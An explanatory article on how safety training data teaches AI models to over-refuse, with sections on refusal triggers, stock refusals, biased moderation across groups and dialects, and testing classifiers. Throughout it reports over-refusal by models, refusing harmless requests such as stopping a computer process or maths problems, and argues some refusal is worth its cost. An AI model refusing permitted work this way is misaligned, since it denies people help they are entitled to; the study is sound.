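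| Request | Contains "kill"? | Intends harm? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour's parrot? | yes | yes | refuse |
| How do I kill my landlord's roses without getting caught? | yes | yes | refuse |
| How do I bake sourdough bread? | no | no | answer |
| How do I change a bicycle tyre? | no | no | answer |

A model can give the right response in every row by refusing requests with harmful intent or by refusing requests that contain "kill". The word rule fails only on requests that the data leaves out. A model that follows it refuses "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The same rule also causes misses, because the model answers "How do I make sure my neighbour's parrot never wakes up?", which has harmful intent but doesn't contain "kill".

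A small classifier shows how training splits the credit between the word and the intent. It gives each request the score

$$s = b + w_1 x_{\text{word}} + w_2 x_{\text{intent}}$$

where each $x$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and refuses if $s$ is positive. Suppose training finds the smallest weights (by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$) that put harmful requests at +1 or above and harmless ones at −1 or below. Gradient training tends towards this kind of solution when the data separates cleanly. The constant $b$ comes out at −1 each time.

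| Training data | Weight on the word | Weight on the intent | Score of a harmless request with "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four rows | 1 | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| The four rows, with a stronger signal from the word | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 (refuse) |
| The four rows and one contrast example | 0 | 2 | −1 (answer) |

A model can usually detect a word more easily than an intention, so $x_{\text{word}}$ is 2 instead of 1 to represent the stronger signal. The contrast example, "How do I kill the weeds around my landlord's roses?", is paired with the second request in the data. It is harmless but contains "kill", so the classifier can no longer put any weight on the word.

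One pair is enough here because the classifier has only two features, but a real model can pick up thousands of cues. In this data, "without getting caught" still appears only in a harmful request, so it takes another pair to stop a model from using that phrase as its next shortcut.

### Refusal triggers

Harmful requests also contain a lot of ordinary wording. For example, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" is politely phrased and mentions making a video, and a model trained to refuse it may learn to associate both features with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless parts of a request "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

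To extract them, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request with only the harmful content removed. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then gave GPT-4o each rewrite and tried again if it refused.

The researchers fine-tuned an uncensored Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. The model's refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. For loose rewrites, which dropped several details of the original request, it rose only to 45.4%.

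To remedy this, they use the triggers themselves as harmless training examples. They compared 248 triggers with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
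| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (average of three tests) | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The matched examples did far better at preventing refusals of harmless requests than a generic set about 90 times as large, but about four more attacks per hundred succeeded. Xue and colleagues write that their data brings refusals below the starting level, but in their own figures the average refusal rate over the five harmless tests rose from 6.5% before safety training to 28.5% after it.

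The generic examples are also a weak baseline. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has gone badly wrong, and refusal triggers can't easily explain it because maths problems look so little like harmful requests. A more convincing comparison replaced the matched examples with loose rewrites of them. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, about as high as with the 22,000 generic examples, so how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones mattered more than how many there were.

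How much safety is lost depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the model answered 25.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench when trained with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with generic ones. All these figures come from searching for stock refusal phrases, so they miss refusals worded differently.

### How refusal spreads during training

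Training on one request affects others because a model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a developer takes a small training step towards refusing request $a$, the effect on request $b$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log p(\text{refuse} \mid b) \approx \eta\; g_a \cdot g_b$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make a refusal of each request more likely. The more the two directions agree, the more the refusal spreads.

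Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated a similar quantity for small samples of prompts. This quantity was high between harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming wording, and ordinary safety training barely changed it.

They also tracked the effect while fine-tuning three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. By the end, the two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Both rates rose together during training.

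Even ordinary prompts were affected early in training. For "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the probability that the smallest model assigned to a list of stock refusals reached about 10%. This doesn't mean that it refused one ordinary request in ten, since a model can give refusals some probability and still answer. The probability also rose sharply across a set of 300 ordinary prompts.

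Thousands of correctly answered harmless requests don't cancel this effect. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Refusals are much alike, so the changes they make to the parameters add up, while helpful answers differ from one another and change the parameters in many directions.

The researchers measured the share of the gradients' total squared size that lay along the ten strongest directions in Llama 2 7B. It was 78% for harmful requests paired with refusals and 29% for ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Pairing the ordinary requests with refusals raised the share to 57%, so the similarity of the refusals accounts for much of the concentration, but not all of it.

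Chen and colleagues also found that harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones become harder to tell apart in the model's later layers. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated them with an AUROC of 0.86 at layer 13 of 32, but only 0.68 at layer 29.

### Stock refusals make the shortcut stronger

If the problem arises partly because the refusals in training are too similar, changing them should help even when the requests stay the same. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this by fine-tuning models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered harmless but alarmingly worded prompts from XSTest and harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct.

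| Answer to harmful requests in training | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| A reason, then the refusal | 60% | 4% |
| A reason alone | 71% | 6% |
| A reason alone that names what the user asked for | 80% | 5% |

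The friendly opening "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as a refusal. The harm apparently comes from using one fixed opening only for alarming requests. The model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains an alarming word, and the rest of the answer then follows from it.

A further experiment ties the effect to particular words. The researchers trained one model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The training answers gave reasons alone, except that the roughly 51 answers to requests containing the model's word also included a stock refusal. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. The model trained on refusals for "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, but did as well as before on "drug", "kill" and "steal".

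The other words showed the same pattern, with drops of 6 to 12 points for "drug", "kill" and "steal". The drop for "money" was the largest, from 60% to 36%, but answers to the money questions also fell to 42% in all the other models, so little of the drop is specific to the word. The samples are also small, and the 6-point drop for "kill" represents three questions.

Training on reasons is an easy remedy because it only requires editing existing answers. It did a few points worse than training on the usual refusals on direct harmful requests. On four tests with disguised or adversarial requests, Llama's average rate of harmful answers was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the usual refusals.

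Developers who want to keep explicit refusals can train the model to give a reason first. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests from Ganguli and colleagues' red-team data. Before each refusal, they inserted a short explanation of what the user was asking for. Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained with explanations written by GPT-4, compared with 64% when trained without explanations. In both cases, it answered 1% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

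The explanation appears to help because the model has already written what the request means before it would refuse. When asked how to kill a Python process, a smaller model trained this way first wrote that this was a programming operation, then gave the command. But poor explanations can make a model somewhat less safe. Gemma 2 9B answered 10% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct when trained on its own explanations, compared with 3% with GPT-4's explanations and 7% with none.

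### How many refusals are too many?

More safety data can make over-refusal worse, but the amount that does so varies widely between models. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave four already-trained assistants extra preference training with DPO. Every prompt was a harmful request, usually disguised. The chosen answer was safe, and the rejected answer was the model's own unsafe response.

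The success rate of attacks fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for three of the models most of that drop came from the first 2,000 training examples. Beyond 2,000, Llama 3.1 70B began refusing alarming but harmless requests, and with close to 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of them. The other models' refusal rates stayed fairly level.

The researchers then trained two of the models on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama 3.1 8B refused 35% of requests in a broad set of harmless requests that sound alarming, and 70% in a harder set. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed stable throughout. The larger training sets drew on additional unlabelled sources, so the content changed along with the amount. The DataRx experiments showed that the content of safety data can matter more than its quantity.

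Qwen 2.5 72B may have refused fewer harmless requests partly because the training had less effect on it. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than the Qwen model after only 1,000 examples, and Llama 3.1 70B was both the safest of the four models and the most prone to over-refusal. A developer therefore can't assume that an amount of safety data that worked for another model will suit their own, and has to measure refusals of harmless requests as they add data.

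Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into this kind of training. That makes sense if the only goal is to stop attacks, but then nothing in the training discourages the model from refusing every request that sounds alarming.

### Adding alarming but harmless requests

Few datasets contain enough harmless requests that sound dangerous, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 of them in 44 categories for *FalseReject*. They started by extracting people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts. One language model used these to write requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Another judged whether each request was unsafe, and the first model used its comments in the next attempt. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and a final check found it harmless.

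The answers help with the safe readings of a request and explain the concern about the unsafe ones. This suits ambiguous requests, which are common in the dataset. The human annotators who checked the test set looked for requests that a model could answer safely given enough context, which is a weaker standard than being harmless.

The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Its score on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that strong models tend to refuse, rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. Its safety score on SORRY-Bench also rose slightly, from 94.7% to 95.6%.

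However, Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that gave the same kind of hedged answer to every alarming request would score 100% on both without telling them apart. Some of their models score nearly that high. With examples of step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 100% on OR-Bench-Hard and 97.8% on SORRY-Bench. The results show that outright refusals fell without a rise in harmful answers, but not that users with harmless requests got full answers.

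Adding harmless requests that sound alarming doesn't always reduce refusals. Lu and colleagues added 250 such requests from XSTest to their training data. On four other test sets, the average refusal rate fell from 28% to 22.5% for one model and didn't change for the other two. The added requests made up only 1.2% of the data and weren't matched to the harmful requests in it. Xue and colleagues used about as many contrast examples as the harmful requests they were derived from.

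### Separating the two kinds of request inside the model

Lu and colleagues got much better results from the same 250 requests by using them before safety training. They trained each model to make its internal activity for these requests differ from its activity for 500 harmful ones, then carried out the usual safety training. Average refusals on the four outside tests fell to between 8.5% and 12%, and safety scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary safety training or improved. The models lost some general knowledge, though. For example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

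All the harmless requests used in this method came from XSTest and all the harmful ones from HH-RLHF, so the model could have learned, in part, to tell the two datasets apart, as Fomin's classifiers did. The gains on other test sets suggest that it also learned something more general.

Chen and colleagues keep a similar separation step and also change the updates themselves. They found that the updates from alarming harmless requests pointed partly in the same direction as those from refusals, even though the target answers were helpful. Their method, GOAL, subtracts that part. If the columns of $V$ are the ten main directions of the refusal gradients, an update $g$ from an alarming harmless request becomes

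$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

and the updates from harmful requests stay as they are. The training set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 alarming harmless ones. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The counts in the last column follow from the published safety scores.

| Training | OR-Bench-Hard answered | OKTest answered | Unsafe answers to 516 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
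| None | 26% | 76% | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66% | 92% | 11 |
| Plain fine-tuning, with harmful examples at half weight | 69% | 97% | 63 |
| The method of Lu and colleagues | 73% | 92% | 18 |
| GOAL | 77% | 97% | 7 |

Both tests contain harmless requests with alarming wording, but some of the training requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, so only OKTest was new to the models. Most of the improvement came from plain fine-tuning on 500 examples, a fifth of them harmless but alarmingly worded. GOAL added 5 points on OKTest and 11 on OR-Bench-Hard, and it reduced safety less than plain fine-tuning did. Lu and colleagues' method did no better than plain fine-tuning on OKTest, though this test comes from researchers promoting a rival method.

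GOAL helps newer models less. Llama 2, released in 2023, refused so many harmless requests that almost any treatment helped. Qwen3 8B answered 84% of OR-Bench-Hard before any extra training, and both plain fine-tuning and GOAL raised this to only 86%. A developer could reasonably start with well-chosen examples, which need no change to the training method, and try GOAL only if over-refusal persists.

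### When is too much refusal the better mistake?

Some over-refusal may be worth accepting if answering a harmful request would do enough damage. If answering a harmful request is $w$ times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the probability that the request is harmful exceeds $1/(1+w)$. For help with a biological weapon, $w$ could be in the thousands or far higher, and a model should then refuse even when the user is almost certainly a student or a novelist. For a rude poem, $w$ may be below 1, and a model should then refuse only if the request is more likely to be harmful than not.

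The same gain in safety can therefore be worthwhile in one category but not in another. Suppose 10,000 requests on some subject sound alarming and 100 of them are harmful. A strict model refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 2,970 of the harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 90 and 990. The strict model prevents eight more harmful answers but refuses 1,980 more harmless requests, or about 250 for each harmful answer it prevents. Most people would accept that tradeoff for requests about nerve gas, but hardly anyone would for requests for mild insults.

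Refusing harmless requests can also do damage, as when a model won't help people defend a computer network. Instead of refusing outright or answering in full, a model can answer in part, for example by explaining how to recognise and treat a poisoning but not how to cause one.

This is a reason to set the weight on refusals separately for each category of harm rather than use one weight for all of them. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight for all harmful examples, unsafe answers rose steeply and helpfulness improved only slightly. They didn't try lowering the weight only for milder harms.

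It is uncertain whether weighting a category would affect refusals only in that category. In the five-word experiment, stock refusals for "shoot" hardly affected harmless questions about drugs or theft, which is encouraging. But if most refusals push a model in the same few directions, as the gradient measurements suggest, a heavy weight on weapons could still raise refusals elsewhere. It would also strengthen any shortcut within the weapons category, so contrast pairs are most needed in the categories that a developer weights most heavily towards refusal.

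## Which groups and languages do skewed safety data harm?

A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of harm, much as an assistant can learn to refuse any request containing "kill". This risk is highest for groups that attract a lot of abuse, because the abuse collected for training includes their names, while harmless mentions of the same groups are much less likely to end up in the data.

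The resulting false alarms block people who are talking about a group, often its own members, while misses let abuse of the group through.

### How a name becomes evidence of harm

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave the first clear account of the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than in comments overall, so the skew affected words for groups that people attack, not identity words in general.

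The researchers' remedy was to add harmless text containing each affected word until the word was no more common in toxic text than elsewhere. If a word appears in $h$ toxic and $s$ harmless comments, and $\pi$ is the toxic share of all comments, the number of harmless examples to add is

$$n = h\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - s$$

For "gay", $h$ is about 370 and $s$ is about 270, so $n$ is about 3,200. Dixon and colleagues added a total of 4,620 passages for all the words. They took these from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments containing the words were too rare to collect.

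They then tested the classifier on template sentences that differed only in the group named. For each of 51 identity terms, they measured how far the false alarm rate was from the overall rate. The total of these gaps fell by 29%, a real improvement for very little data, but most of the disparity remained. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce the total at all. The classifier's AUROC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

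Markov and colleagues found the same fault in an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which confidently rated the phrase "black women." as hateful. Their models could also flag "all immigrants.", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. Adding the 69,000 synthetic examples described earlier raised AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

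A classifier's overall performance score can rise even if the classifier still treats some groups worse than others. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't remove the bias completely. The word "gay" could still raise a text's score for hate, and "her" could raise its score for sexual content.

Adding harmless text also can't fix every cause of bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the makeup of a site's users and the labellers' prejudices as possible sources, alongside how developers choose items to label. If labellers tend to mark harmless sentences about Muslims as toxic, having them label more such sentences will strengthen the bias.

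### The same group can suffer both errors

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. The services tended to wrongly flag content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also flagged replies that argued against hate, and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. But they missed a lot of implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ or disabled people.

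The kind of error Amazon's service makes depends on the wording of the text. In a collection of implicit hate, it missed 52% of the hateful texts but flagged only 7% of the harmless ones. On short, explicit posts, it missed 20% of the hateful ones and flagged 44% of the harmless ones. A classifier that relies on names and slurs would behave this way, because it would flag harmless sentences that contain those words and miss insults that don't.

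LGBTQIA+ people are therefore harmed by both errors, and changing the threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other. The worst result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and the services may have changed since.

### Forty prompts in dialect

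How someone writes can also trigger a filter. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters for image generators, so their prompts describe pictures rather than ask questions. They used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English.

One existing filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. Adding random typos to the standard English prompts barely changed the filter's false alarm rate, so the dialects themselves, not just unfamiliar spelling, affected what it flagged.

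OpenAI's moderation service missed most of the harmful prompts, catching 30.0% in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It raised almost no false alarms in either. Typos alone produced more than half of the drop in detection.

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues trained their own classifier on data with varying amounts of dialect. They kept the training set the same size, which works out to about 4,150 prompts, and repeated each experiment ten times. They measured accuracy separately for the harmless and harmful prompts in each variety of English. The table shows the average accuracy for the worst-served group, with the standard deviation across runs. The counts of dialect prompts are calculated from the size of the training set.

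| Standard English in the training data | Prompts in dialect | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 68.2% ± 17.3 |
| 99.5% | about 20 | 84.6% ± 19.7 |
| 99% | about 40 | 99.5% ± 1.0 |
| 97.5% | about 100 | 99.1% ± 1.5 |

With no dialect in the training data, average accuracy was still 95.04%, so a developer who checked only that figure would see no problem. The gap between dialects and standard English came almost entirely from false alarms. The gap also varied so much between runs that a developer who trained the classifier only once could easily have missed it.

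About 40 prompts, eight in each dialect, were enough to close the gap. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the classifier could partly rely on style to tell them apart. With balanced data it was almost perfect, which safety classifiers never are on real traffic. The dialect prompts were also machine-written, and no native speakers checked them. Closing the gap in real conversations would probably take many more examples.

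### When a script looks dangerous

Translation can create the same problem on a larger scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier for prompts in 46 languages, built by Astroware AI. The developers first translated only the harmful examples, so all the text in non-Latin scripts in the data was harmful. The classifier learned to flag the script itself, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

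To fix this, the developers translated each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that every language has both harmful and harmless examples. They describe the result as roughly balanced within each language, apart from the harmful examples, typically 5% to 20%, that the translating models refused to translate. But losing even a fifth of the harmful examples would leave a harmful share of 44%, and the published share is between 25% and 36% in every language group except English, so the classifier received more harmless than harmful text in each of these groups.

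The next table shows the results for the smaller of the two models, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False alarms | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Mostly European | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
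| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The classifier now flags harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script languages about as often as in English, so a non-Latin script alone no longer seems to trigger it. (The developers' figure for English, 4.3%, comes from a different set of tests.) But it flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, and it also misses more harm in these languages than in any of the others.

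The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples in these two groups. Their figures don't support this, because Chinese, Japanese and Korean have an even smaller share of harmful examples and a third as many false alarms. Such a shortage would also normally cause missed harmful content, not false alarms. Poor translations are another possible cause. The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data, so the error rates for their speakers are unknown.

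### Assistants and other guard models

Other recent tests also find large differences between languages in how often models refuse harmless requests, though the rate is not always lower in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three openly available assistants. Llama refused 25.0% of harmless requests in Amharic and 6.4% in English, and Olmo refused 47.9% in Czech and 10.3% in English, but Apertus refused 20.8% in English and 5.2% in Estonian. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest refusal rates.

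Safety classifiers can also perform worse in widely spoken languages other than English. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 75.8 on English prompts and 56.3 on prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. These scores don't show whether speakers of those languages got more false alarms or less protection.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measured missed harm and false alarms separately in ten African languages. Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless prompts. Closed models from large companies made far fewer errors of either kind.

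Azime and colleagues also found that weak models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers in African languages were garbled or incomplete, not because they had detected the harm. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make these models look safer than they are, and that apparent safety could disappear as their command of the language improved.

### What the remedies need

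Writing balanced templates requires a list of the affected groups and someone who knows how people talk about them. Dixon and colleagues compiled their 51 terms by hand, so any group they left out got no direct help. Templates built around group names also do little to address implicit hate, which may never name the group.

**Balanced sampling** keeps the same data but shows the model equal numbers of examples from each group. It needs at least a few examples per group and a record of each example's group. Kim and colleagues tried it on data that was 99.5% standard English, and accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 84.6% to 90.8%. With standard deviations of 17 to 20 points over ten runs, that difference could easily be chance. A more complex method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss reached 91.5%, but that improvement is no clearer.

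Sampling can't replace data, probably because it repeats the same few examples. With about 20 prompts in dialect, each combination of dialect and label has only about two examples. Balancing the groups means showing the model each of these prompts roughly 170 times in one pass through the data. One wrong label could then mislead the model about half of a group.

Translating harmful text requires a model that will do it accurately and a way to check the result. Both are hardest to find for languages with little data. In one case, a translation model wrote a refusal in Swahili, and the HaloGuard pipeline stored the refusal as a harmless example. In a trial with Amharic, the automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful text that were accurate according to other checks, so the developers turned it off for Amharic and some other African languages.

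**Collecting data with native speakers** should catch more of these faults, but it takes qualified people in every language. For *AfriGuard*, a language model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and annotators corrected the machine translations. This produced about 2,000 prompts per language. After training on such data, a small model called Tiny Aya Earth improved its average F1 at telling harmful from harmless prompts in the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%.

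These prompts still began in English, so they may lack the slang and mixed languages that people use. Azime and colleagues also didn't compare their data with a plain translation of an existing English dataset, so it's unclear how much the local scenarios and native reviewers helped.

Safety training in some languages may also help in languages with no safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained assistants on safety examples built from templates in many languages and held out 16 others. Llama's refusals of harmless requests fell from 25.0% to zero in Amharic, which was in the training data, and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, one of the held-out languages. A developer with no Basque examples could therefore start with other languages, then pay Basque speakers to check the model's responses to harmless and harmful requests, since fewer refusals are an improvement only if the model still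 declines the harmful ones.

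## How can one tell whether curation worked?

A drop in refusals can mean that a model has learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, or only that it has become more compliant. Developers can't tell which from how carefully they curated the training data, so they have to test the trained model. Like training sets, test sets have few examples of rare harms, and they contain wrong labels and repeated requests.

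### Precision at the natural base rate

A balanced test set, with as many harmful examples as harmless ones, can measure a classifier's recall but not its precision in use, which falls as harm becomes rarer.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 and tested it on 6,998 pairs, 3.56% of them harmful. It had a precision of 75% and a recall of 88%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 73 pairs, or 1.1% of the harmless pairs. With the same error rates, its precision would be 99% on a balanced test set and 7.5% in traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

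A developer who knows the false alarm rate can work out precision for any base rate, but a balanced test usually measures that rate too coarsely. If a classifier flags none of the 500 harmless examples in a test, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If it also catches 90% of harmful conversations and one in 1,000 conversations is harmful, its precision in use could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. The harmless examples in a balanced test may also be much easier to classify than ordinary traffic, or look much more alarming.

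The direct remedy is a test set at the natural base rate. The developer draws conversations at random from recent traffic and labels all of them, without rebalancing them. The conversations should be newer than the training data, and none should nearly duplicate a training example. Mishra and colleagues' test set doesn't quite qualify, because its 3.56% rate reflects the prompts and models they chose.

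Such a test set requires a lot of labelling. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a random 10,000 conversations would include about ten harmful ones. If the classifier caught eight of them, its true recall could be from 44% to 97%. Mishra and colleagues had about 249 harmful pairs, and the 95% interval for their best classifier's AUPRC still ran from 0.84 to 0.93. The intervals for the other four classifiers overlapped, so the researchers didn't rank them.

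### A stratified estimate

Developers can use fewer labels by sampling the flagged and unflagged conversations separately, then scaling each result up to the size of its group. For example, if a classifier flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, they would scale the result from the flagged sample up to 10,000 conversations and the result from the unflagged sample up to 990,000.

| | Conversations | Checked by people | Harmful among those checked | Estimated harmful in the group |
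|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 (0.05%) | 495 |

Estimated precision is 40%, and estimated recall is

$$\frac{4{,}000}{4{,}000 + 495} \approx 89\%$$

The precision estimate is solid, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 44%. The recall estimate depends on the one harmful conversation that reviewers found among the 2,000. If they had found none, estimated recall would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 80%. The 95% interval for one case in 2,000 is about 0.0013% to 0.28%, so the classifier may have missed as few as 13 harmful conversations or as many as 2,750. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%, even if the figure of 4,000 is exact.

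If reviewers checked 20,000 unflagged conversations and found ten harmful ones, the range would narrow to between 81% and 94%. Checking mainly conversations that scored just below the threshold would find more missed cases per label but, as in active learning, it would reveal little about harmful conversations that score near zero.

A developer can tell whether curation improved a classifier without knowing its recall, by checking the conversations on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose each version flags 10,000 conversations, 8,000 of them flagged by both. Reviewers check 500 of the 2,000 that only the old version flagged and find 50 harmful ones, which suggests 200 in all. They check 500 of the 2,000 that only the new version flagged and find 150, which suggests 600. The new version therefore catches about 400 more harmful conversations, give or take 100, with the same number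 of flags. Harmful conversations that both versions missed don't affect the comparison.

### When the test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If a model fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

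By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a failure. A service with a million conversations a day like those tested could then have up to 1,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will encounter. Running the same ten scenarios 300 times each produces 3,000 trials but reveals little about an eleventh scenario.

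### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels limit the score that even a perfect classifier can get. Two people labelled 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, and a Gemini model labelled the same pairs. The published agreement rates imply that if the first person's labels were treated as correct, the second person would have an F1 of only 0.70. If the Gemini model's labels were treated as correct, the two people would score 0.85 and 0.71.

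The Gemini model also labelled the full training and test sets. A classifier that scored higher than both people on these 1,050 pairs wouldn't necessarily be better at identifying harm, since it could have learned the Gemini model's mistakes from the training labels, and repeating them in the test would raise its score.

The limit becomes stricter as harm becomes rarer. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are harmful, and labellers catch them all but also mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. About half of the "harmful" labels in the test set are then wrong, so a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of about 50%. In the stratified example, one labelling mistake per 2,000 harmless conversations would be enough to produce the single "missed" case. Rechecking every "harmful" label is therefore as worthwhile in the test set as in the training set.

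The test labels have to follow the same policy as the training labels. If a developer relabels the training set under a clearer policy but leaves the test labels unchanged, a model that has learned the new policy correctly may score worse than the old model.

### Testing harmful and harmless requests together

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, so a perfect score means little unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

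In a small experiment, Skye and Eam (2026, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*) gave an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to make an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4 12B safe again by writing training examples and fine-tuning on them. GPT-6.1 Sol could test each attempt on 338 development questions, and the researchers held back another 337 for a final test.

| Final test | Harmful help given | Harmless requests refused |
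|---|---|---|
| Google's official release | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 8 of 348 (2.3%) |
| Uncensored version | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 0 of 348 |
| Uncensored version after fine-tuning | 1 of 663 (0.2%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The fine-tuned model is much safer than Google's official release on harmful requests, but it also refuses about three times as many harmless ones. Skye and Eam combined several measures into one score, which was 93.3 for the fine-tuned model and 79.5 for the official release. A reader who saw only that score would miss the added refusals.

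Skye and Eam had ruled out any version that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. The chosen version met this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the final test. This is common when researchers try many versions on the same questions and keep the best, because its score is partly due to a chance fit with those questions.

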